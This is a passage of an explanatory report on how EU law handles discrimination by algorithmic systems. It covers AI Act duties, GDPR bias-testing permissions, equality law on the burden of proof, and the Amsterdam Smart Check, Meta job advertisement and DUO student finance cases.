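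Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. These requirements would help if the software company had trained its model on too few people from group B. They would help less if the data are accurate and members of group B really do move more often, because a model can learn the residence rule from perfectly representative data. The bank also chooses the minimum score, so the company may not know how many people from each group will pass.

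Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank will have to describe how it will use its scoring system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm those groups could suffer, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. The bank must report the results to the market surveillance authority.

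An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants has no such duty. Even for the bank, Article 27 doesn't expressly require pass rates for each group or a comparison with other rules, and it gives applicants no right to see the assessment. The AI Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment and gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, the task of developing a questionnaire. How much the assessment reveals about discrimination will depend largely on whether the questionnaire requires figures.

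Calculating pass rates by ethnic origin requires data on applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR treats this as a special category of data, along with data on health, religion and sexual orientation, and forbids organisations to process it unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing pass rates by sex or age is legally easier.

Through the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added such an exception as Article 4a. It replaces a narrower one in Article 10(5) that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

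- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes;
- it controls and documents access, so that only authorised people see the data;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
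- its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

This permission supports the duty that Article 10 places on providers of high-risk systems. The second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The bank may therefore collect data on ethnic origin to test its results. It may also decide not to, and then truthfully say that it knows of no disparity.

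Some people will object that a bank shouldn't hold data such as applicants' ethnic origin. The data could leak, an employee could misuse it, or future managers could use it for another purpose. Applicants may also doubt that a lender who asks about their ethnic origin will ignore the answer. Recital 9 of the AI Omnibus states, however, that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination, and that the safeguards keep the exception narrow.

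The reply is convincing where a test needs the data, since a bank can't measure an ethnic disparity without some information about ethnic origin. But the safeguards also disadvantage the people they protect. The ban on access by other parties makes it harder for independent researchers to check a bank's figures, and the bank may have deleted the data by the time an applicant sues.

Recital 9 states that the permission should apply from the Act's general starting date, so that providers can test their systems before the high-risk rules begin. It has therefore been available since August 2026.

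### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had tried much of what Articles 10 and 27 will require. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a system to flag welfare applications for further investigation. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit people's homes, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city chose a readable type of model called an "explainable boosting machine". The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* says the city's system, Smart Check, showed which data had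 led to a flag, and lists assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights.

When the city tested the first version on real applications, without consequences for the applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. An explanation of the 15 inputs would not have revealed this. The city found it by comparing results, which also meant choosing what to compare. Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the original model:

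| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. If the true share of applications that need investigation differs between groups, no useful model can equalise all of these measures. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

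It then reweighted past cases in the training data according to whether the person had a Western nationality. This almost closed the gap on the chosen measure, but widened it on the last measure and made the model less fair to parents.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. With so few applications, chance could account for part of this change. But Smart Check also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city stopped the pilot that November.

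The training data was one likely cause of the excess flags, because more than half of the past cases in it needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Readable models and bias tests can still be useful. In this experiment, the tests gave the city the evidence to stop, and publishing the model let journalists examine it, although data protection law meant that the city had to run their analyses itself and share only totals. But the experiment also shows that a model can pass a bias test and still treat groups unequally when it is used on new applicants, so one test before launch is not enough.

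Bias remained after the pilot ended, because the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, who its tests had shown were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

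## What a person can do about discrimination

Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than three years, uses a scoring model that learned this rule from past loans. A refused applicant from ethnic group B suspects that the rule works against her group, but she has only her refusal letter and doesn't know that the lender approved 80% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B.

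| Route | Who decides | What she needs | What she can get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under the AI Act | Market surveillance authority | Grounds to think that someone infringed the Act | Action against the company | No compensation |
| Equality body | The body itself | A plausible complaint | Advice, an inquiry, an opinion, sometimes help in court | Powers differ between countries |
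| Equality claim | National court | Facts that suggest discrimination | Compensation or another sanction | The lender has the figures |
| GDPR claim | National court | A breach, damage and a link between them | Compensation | The breach may not have cost her the loan |
| Collective action | National court, after an organisation sues | A breach of a consumer law on an EU list | An order to stop, compensation for a group | The equality directives are not on the list |

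### A complaint under the AI Act

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they aren't the victim. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own procedures. It can investigate the system and order the company to correct or withdraw it, but it can't award a rejected loan applicant compensation or make the lender give her the loan.

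Data protection law gives complainants a right that the AI Act does not. If a data protection authority doesn't deal with a person's complaint, or gives her no news of it for three months, she can take the authority to court.

The applicant may also struggle to say which rule the companies broke, because discrimination does not in itself infringe the AI Act. She would have to claim, for example, that the provider never examined its data for bias or did so badly, and she can't learn that from her letter. She has been able to complain since August 2026, but the high-risk duties don't apply yet, and the exemption for older systems may protect the lender even once they do.

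A complaint about a bank usually goes to the financial supervisor. A rejected job applicant might have to approach two authorities. If the employer screens CVs with a tool built on a general-purpose model, and the same company made both the tool and the model, the AI Office supervises that company and a national authority supervises the employer. The European Parliament and Council introduced this division in its present form through the AI Omnibus. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office must answer within four months, but there is no such deadline for answering the person who complained.

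The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, and can fine the company for infringing any provision of the Act that applies to it. That includes Article 86, which is not on the Act's ordinary list of fines. A company that used its own model to screen its job applicants could therefore be fined for refusing to explain a rejection, while an ordinary employer might not be.

### What an equality body can find out

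The applicant has no right to see the provider's technical documentation, but an equality body can get it if needed to fulfil its mandate. Article 77 gives this power to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

Under the AI Omnibus, an equality body now sends its request for documents to the market surveillance authority, which must provide them without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer. This adds a step, which could cause delays if the authority is busy. According to Recital 36 of the Omnibus, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

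If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system. In the applicant's case, testers could run the model on invented people who differ only in how long they have lived at their address. This would show that recent moves lower the score, but the testers would also need the lender's records or population statistics to show that people in group B move more often.

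Two directives from 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work, and Directive 2024/1499 covers most of the other areas in EU equality law. Under both, equality bodies must be independent, have adequate resources, help victims for free and have the power to carry out inquiries. Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law. If the applicant's country is late, its equality body may still have only its old powers.

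The directives also let each country choose how its equality body can take part in court cases, as long as the body can do at least one of three things: sue on behalf of victims, support victims who sue, or sue in its own name in the public interest. The choice matters when no victim knows what happened. A woman who doesn't know that an algorithm hid a job advertisement from her can't complain about it, so an equality body that may only support victims would have no case to support.

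### Three judgments on missing information

A loan applicant can challenge ethnic discrimination directly under equality law. Directive 2000/43 bans it in access to services, including loans, and lets her sue in a national court. She must first establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination. The lender then has to prove that it did not discriminate, for example by justifying the residence rule. *Les conséquences du renversement de la charge de la preuve*, an article on the case law, describes this procedure as lightening the victim's burden without removing it.

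The CJEU developed the idea in a case about pay at the Danish company Danfoss. According to *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a summary by the Czech government office (Úřad vlády ČR), Danfoss paid individual supplements for mobility, training and seniority. A woman couldn't find out why a man doing the same work earned more. Her union could show only that men in the same wage group earned more on average.

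The CJEU held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate. Otherwise, employees would have no effective protection. The employer can hardly meet this burden without explaining how it applies its criteria, so the rule also makes the system more transparent.

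Danfoss would help the applicant if she knew the pass rates, but she doesn't. Two later judgments deal with people who were refused such evidence. In the first, Patrick Kelly, a teacher, was turned down for a training course at an Irish university. According to *CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), he believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman offered a place, and he wanted to see the other applicants' details. In 2011 the CJEU held that EU equality law gave him no right to them. It added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the rule on the burden of proof, and left the national court to decide whether this had happened. Even where a claimant can obtain information, EU confidentiality rules may limit what he sees.

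Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer born in 1961, answered two advertisements from the German company Speech Design for an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She suspected discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person the company had hired. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) confirmed that she had no right to see it. But a national court may treat a complete refusal to give information as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. It may also consider that the company never disputed her qualifications and still didn't interview her. National law may allow statistics as evidence.

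Meister lost when her case returned to Germany, which shows that the refusal may be weak evidence without other facts. The loan applicant's position is weaker than Meister's in one respect, because the lender gave her a reason and it was true. If she asks for the pass rates and the lender doesn't answer, she can rely on that silence, but she'll want other evidence as well.

A consumer organisation could help her collect statistics. If it found 50 applicants from each group, it could expect about 40 from group A and 25 from group B to have received the loan. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap. With only ten applicants from each group, the expected 8 and 5 would prove little. The organisation would also have to avoid surveying mainly people with a grievance, because a survey of refused applicants can't show how many others were approved.

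### Facebook's job advertisements

Outsiders did produce such statistics in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook. In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries, including the Netherlands, and recorded who saw them. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of advertisements for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, reached men, and 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, reached women.

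Global Witness and the Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a statement from their lawyers, stresses that the workings of the algorithm were not public. The complainants were able to bring their complaint without an explanation of how the algorithm chose its audience.

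On 18 February 2025 the Institute found indirect sex discrimination because the test results had established a presumption of it that Meta had not rebutted. Meta acknowledged that data on gender could be part of the algorithm but didn't disprove that this could promote stereotypes. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* adds that the Institute recognised a duty of care, under which Meta should have monitored its algorithm for stereotyping and taken measures to neutralise it.

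Meta had already stopped advertisers from targeting job advertisements by gender, but its algorithm selected the audience based on what it had learned from users' clicks. An advertiser who wanted to reach everyone could still reach mostly men.

The Institute's opinions are not binding, and it can't award damages. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had changed its algorithm for job ads in the United States but not worldwide. France's equality body reached a similar finding later in 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm*.

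This method works less well for loans than for advertisements. Anyone can buy an advertisement and see statistics on its audience, but a loan test would need many applicants with realistic financial histories, which invented people don't have. Real volunteers could take part, but the credit inquiries might lower their credit scores.

### Should an unexplained algorithm shift the burden by itself?

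None of the three judgments requires a company to disprove discrimination merely because it can't or won't explain its algorithm. In Danfoss, the union had shown a pay gap as well as an opaque system, and in Meister the refusal was only one fact among several. A legislature could still adopt such a rule.

The first argument for this rule is that only the lender can compare pass rates by sex or age, which it could do in an afternoon. The present rules also encourage secrecy, because a lender that publishes its criteria makes itself easier to sue. A presumption would reverse that incentive.

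EU law already has a similar rule for pay. Under the Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by 7 June 2026, an employer that hasn't met its main transparency duties must generally prove that it did not discriminate, without the worker first having to show a pay gap.

On the other hand, an opaque model is opaque to everyone. The applicant's neighbour from group A can't understand his refusal either, so the opacity isn't evidence of how the lender treats her group. Everyone also has a sex, an age and an ethnic origin, so if opacity were enough, every refused applicant could make the lender disprove discrimination on each of these grounds. The lender would need sensitive data about its customers to do that, whereas an employer can at least break down its payroll by sex without asking anyone about their religion or health.

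The presumption also would not help the applicant, because the lender clearly explained its residence rule. If only unexplained decisions shifted the burden of proof, the lender could avoid it by sending letters that clearly explain a discriminatory rule.

A lender's refusal to explain its model may be weak evidence of discrimination by itself, but stronger alongside a survey that finds a gap. Suppose, for illustration, that one lender in ten discriminates unlawfully. Of those, 90% refuse to explain their models, but so do 60% of the others, to protect trade secrets. Among 1,000 lenders, 90 that discriminate and 540 that don't would refuse, so a refusal raises the chance of discrimination only from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that a survey finds a gap at 80% of the lenders that discriminate and, by chance or for lawful reasons, at 10% of the others. Among the lenders that refuse, the survey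 would then find a gap at 72 that discriminate and 54 that don't, so a refusal and a gap together raise the chance to 57%.

The refusal is therefore weak evidence by itself but useful alongside other evidence. It would make sense for courts to accept a smaller survey or a rougher comparison when a company withholds its figures, and to order the company to calculate pass rates where it has the data. A court could also ask why a lender never tested its model. Article 4a of the AI Act permits such tests but doesn't require them, and the lender must still justify its rule under equality law.

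### Where the equality directives stop

The applicant can use the rule on the burden of proof because the directives cover ethnic discrimination in lending. If she had suspected age discrimination, the directives wouldn't have helped her.

| Area | Ethnic origin | Sex | Religion, disability, age, sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and vocational training | Covered | Covered | Covered |
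| Goods and services, including loans | Covered | Covered, except media and advertising | Not covered |
| School education | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Welfare benefits | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered |

The directives don't prohibit discrimination against people because they are poor or live in a particular district. They also don't cover differences in treatment based on nationality, although a rule about nationality can sometimes disguise ethnic discrimination. Discrimination based on a combination of grounds is also difficult to establish. If a lender treats women from group B badly but treats other women and men from group B well, a comparison by sex and a separate comparison by ethnic origin may each show only a small gap. In 2016 the CJEU held that two grounds together can't establish discrimination under the employment directive if neither does so alone.

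National laws often go further than the directives. The Consumer Credit Directive also fills part of the gap for consumer loans. Since 20 November 2026 it has prohibited lending conditions that discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, which include age, disability and religion, although lenders can offer different conditions for objective reasons. It has no rule of its own on the burden of proof, so a 70-year-old applicant may have the same right as the applicant from group B but find discrimination harder to prove.

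### Who pays, and for what

If the applicant wins her equality claim, national law determines what she gets. The directives require sanctions to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and these may include compensation. Her financial loss may be small. If she borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at an interest rate three percentage points higher, she lost about €300 in the first year. A court may add something for the insult of being treated worse, but a lawyer could easily cost more than the two amounts combined.

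She could also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The CJEU requires an infringement of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between them. The damage doesn't have to be serious and can be non-material, such as distress. The causal link is harder to prove. If the lender broke the GDPR by ignoring her request for information, it did so after refusing the loan, so she might recover something for the consequences of not getting the information but nothing for the loan. Her claim would be stronger if the scoring itself was unlawful, for instance if the lender made an automated decision that Article 22 didn't allow.

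The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product, but recital 24 states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability, and neither do privacy infringements or purely financial losses. Claims under other laws remain possible. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

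Equality law helps claimants less than product liability law does when a company withholds evidence. Someone physically injured by a faulty AI system can ask a court to order disclosure of evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Meister also had a plausible claim, but the company's refusal to disclose information could count only as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination.

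In 2022, the Commission proposed similar help for other claims. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It could have covered discrimination where national liability law did. Member states and Parliament never agreed on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The applicant now depends on national disclosure rules, which differ widely between countries.

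### Suing as a group

A claim for €300 is rarely worth bringing alone, but 500 such claims add up to €150,000. Directive 2020/1828 on representative actions lets approved organisations, such as consumer associations, sue companies on behalf of many consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop a practice and to order compensation, in one action or two.

They can do this only for breaches of the EU laws listed in the directive. The list includes the GDPR and the AI Act, which was added by its Article 110, in application since 27 July 2026. It doesn't include the equality directives. An organisation could therefore sue a lender for failing to tell customers about a high-risk system, once that duty applies, but couldn't use this directive to sue under Directive 2000/43 over the residence rule.

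The Consumer Credit Directive may offer a way round this. Its predecessor is on the list, and references to the old law now count as references to the new one, so an organisation could probably bring a representative action over the ban on discriminatory lending conditions, which covers ethnic origin. This would be odd, because a person refused a loan could then use a type of collective action that they couldn't use after a discriminatory job rejection, since job applicants generally don't count as consumers.

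Article 80 of the GDPR may help people who face discrimination. It lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf, including for compensation where national law allows it. Countries may let organisations act without such authorisation, but not to claim compensation. To claim compensation, an organisation would therefore have to find the victims and get their authorisation, which is difficult if they don't know that an algorithm rejected them. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reports in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* that there is only limited public information about which recruitment systems are available and who uses them. It wants job applicants to know their rights better.

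### The students whom DUO checked

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, shows what can happen when thousands of people contest decisions one by one. Dutch students get a larger grant if they no longer live with their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a risk score to look for students who falsely claimed to have moved out. According to *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026), the score used the student's type of education, age, and distance from their parents' address. Inspectors then visited students' homes and questioned neighbours.

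None of these inputs is ethnic origin, so a student who received a full explanation of the score would have found nothing about it. But the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The Ministerie van OCW's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* reports that the accountancy firm PwC found it likely that applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents with a migration background were checked more often than even the risk profile would predict. The bias therefore can't have come only from the score. Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation* says it got worse at every stage of the process, until 97% of the students in court cases had a migration background.

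According to DutchNews.nl (2023), DUO accused 10,000 students in ten years. About 6,000 appealed, and 20% of them won. Students also won 25% of almost 1,500 court cases. So fewer than 1,600 students succeeded, even if none won twice. Most of these disputes were about whether a student lived at a particular address, and evidence about that can't reveal a pattern in whom DUO chose to check. Journalists exposed that pattern in 2023 by looking at many cases together.

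After that, the government acknowledged indirect discrimination in March 2024. That November, it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023, because DUO had obtained the information behind them unlawfully. Thousands of appeals had not achieved this. Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years* puts the cost at €61 million, with €47 million for students and €14 million for running the scheme. Split among 10,000 students, the €47 million averages €4,700 each.

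In April 2026 the education minister also accepted liability for damage. The letter to parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), states that the decisions breached both the ban on discrimination and the GDPR, and that the home visits violated students' privacy. It sets out these offers:

| Group | Number of students | Offer |
|---|---|---|
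| Home visit, no penalty | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and a fine or repayment demand | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visits during trials from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | As above, but students must come forward themselves |

Students who accept the fixed sum give up further claims. Those who choose an individual assessment must prove their damage, permanently lose the fixed offer and may end up with less than €2,000. A student who dropped out after having to repay several thousand euros might sensibly take that risk. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help. DUO itself will handle the claims, although some students doubt that it will be objective.

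The fixed sums also go to students who did cheat. Boomsma, a member of parliament, called it unjust to reward fraud and proposed limiting the automatic offers to students whom DUO had wrongly accused. The minister answered that the evidence was unlawful in every case. Separating the two groups would also require investigating thousands of old addresses again without that evidence.

The compensation scheme will cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and should finish in 2030. By then, some students will have waited 21 years since their home visit. They don't have to prove that DUO discriminated against them personally, and most don't even have to apply. Victims of discrimination by a private lender can't count on a similar scheme, because no parliament is pressing the lender to review its old files.

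### What recourse should look like

BEUC wants to connect existing rights, so that a consumer would first request an explanation under Article 86 and then, if the answer pointed to an infringement, complain under Article 85. BEUC argues that this would also help the authorities by giving them better-founded complaints. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and would consider new legislation if guidelines don't work.

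This would not help the applicant from group B much, because she already has a clear explanation. She would need the lender to add a line such as "In our last test, 80% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B received a loan." Article 86 doesn't require that, and many lenders have never run such a test.

Mandatory audits would fill this gap. If every lender had to compare its results by group each year, she could start her case with the lender's own figures, and the lender might drop the rule before she applied. How well this works depends largely on who decides whether the duty applies. New York City has required annual bias audits of certain hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 18 published audits among 391 employers there. The law let employers decide whether their tools were covered, so a missing audit didn't prove a breach.

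Other reformers would rather ban the riskiest practices than audit them. A Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended in June 2026 that public authorities stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The commission warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction, and that acting only afterwards isn't enough. A ban would have protected the DUO students. But authorities would still have to choose whom to check, and a caseworker's hunch can be biased too. Random checks avoid this bias, but they mean visiting more honest people.

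Many applicants most want a human to decide their case again, and in some cases they already have a right to this. A new decision works well for correcting mistakes about one person, such as a wrong moving date. It does little against an indirectly discriminatory rule, because the new reviewer may apply the same three-year minimum and refuse her again. The reviewer would need permission to set the rule aside and consider other evidence, such as five years of punctual rent payments. The DUO checks also show that human involvement does not necessarily remove bias.

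Businesses object to the cost of further duties, and the legislature has partly accepted this objection by postponing the high-risk rules. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the Act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. That is a real expense for a small software company with several products, and audits for every protected group would add to it.

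Repairing the harm is also expensive. The two DUO schemes will cost roughly €54 million in administration, on top of the payments to students. This suggests starting audits with systems that make many decisions about people who can't easily go elsewhere. Audits may not always save more than they cost, since most systems will never cause a scandal of that size. Lenders could also cheaply compare pass rates by sex and age each year, because they already have the data.

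In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a more basic objection to relying on individual rights, warning of a "transparency fallacy". Most people lack the time, money and expertise to request explanations, understand them and go to court. Giving them a right can therefore shift the work of supervision onto those least able to do it, while lawmakers feel they have dealt with the problem. Edwards and Veale put more hope in better design, impact assessments, certification and organisations that can act for many people.

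In the DUO case, some 4,000 of the accused students never appealed, and most of those who appealed lost. A person who works two jobs and speaks little Dutch is less likely to appeal than a law student with an equally good case.

Individual requests can supply evidence for collective action. The Uber drivers combined theirs, and a consumer association could ask 100 loan applicants, some accepted and some refused, to request their data from the same lender. Each applicant would need to send only one letter, and the association could do the statistics. This is more realistic than relying on one person to change the law for everyone, as CK did with her case against Dun & Bradstreet, because few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract.

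Individual rights can complement audits. Auditors may find that a lender treats two groups equally and still miss that one woman's file contains somebody else's debt. She needs an individual right to correct that error, however well the authorities supervise the lender.
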